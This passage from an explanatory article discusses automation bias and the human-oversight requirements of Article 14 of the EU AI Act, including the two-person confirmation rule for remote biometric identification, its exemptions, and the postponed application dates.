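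Awareness alone may not achieve much. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which an AI's judgments influenced people who had been told to ignore them. Being able to override a system is also of little use to someone who has no time to check whether it is wrong, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision.

The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a real but slow check. EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

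*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Time pressure is part of that context. The company that sells ECG software can warn physicians about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many patients each physician sees.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law signed in July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), was that the technical standards were not ready. AI that reads ECGs would probably fall under the 2028 date as part of a medical device. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly,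 but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.
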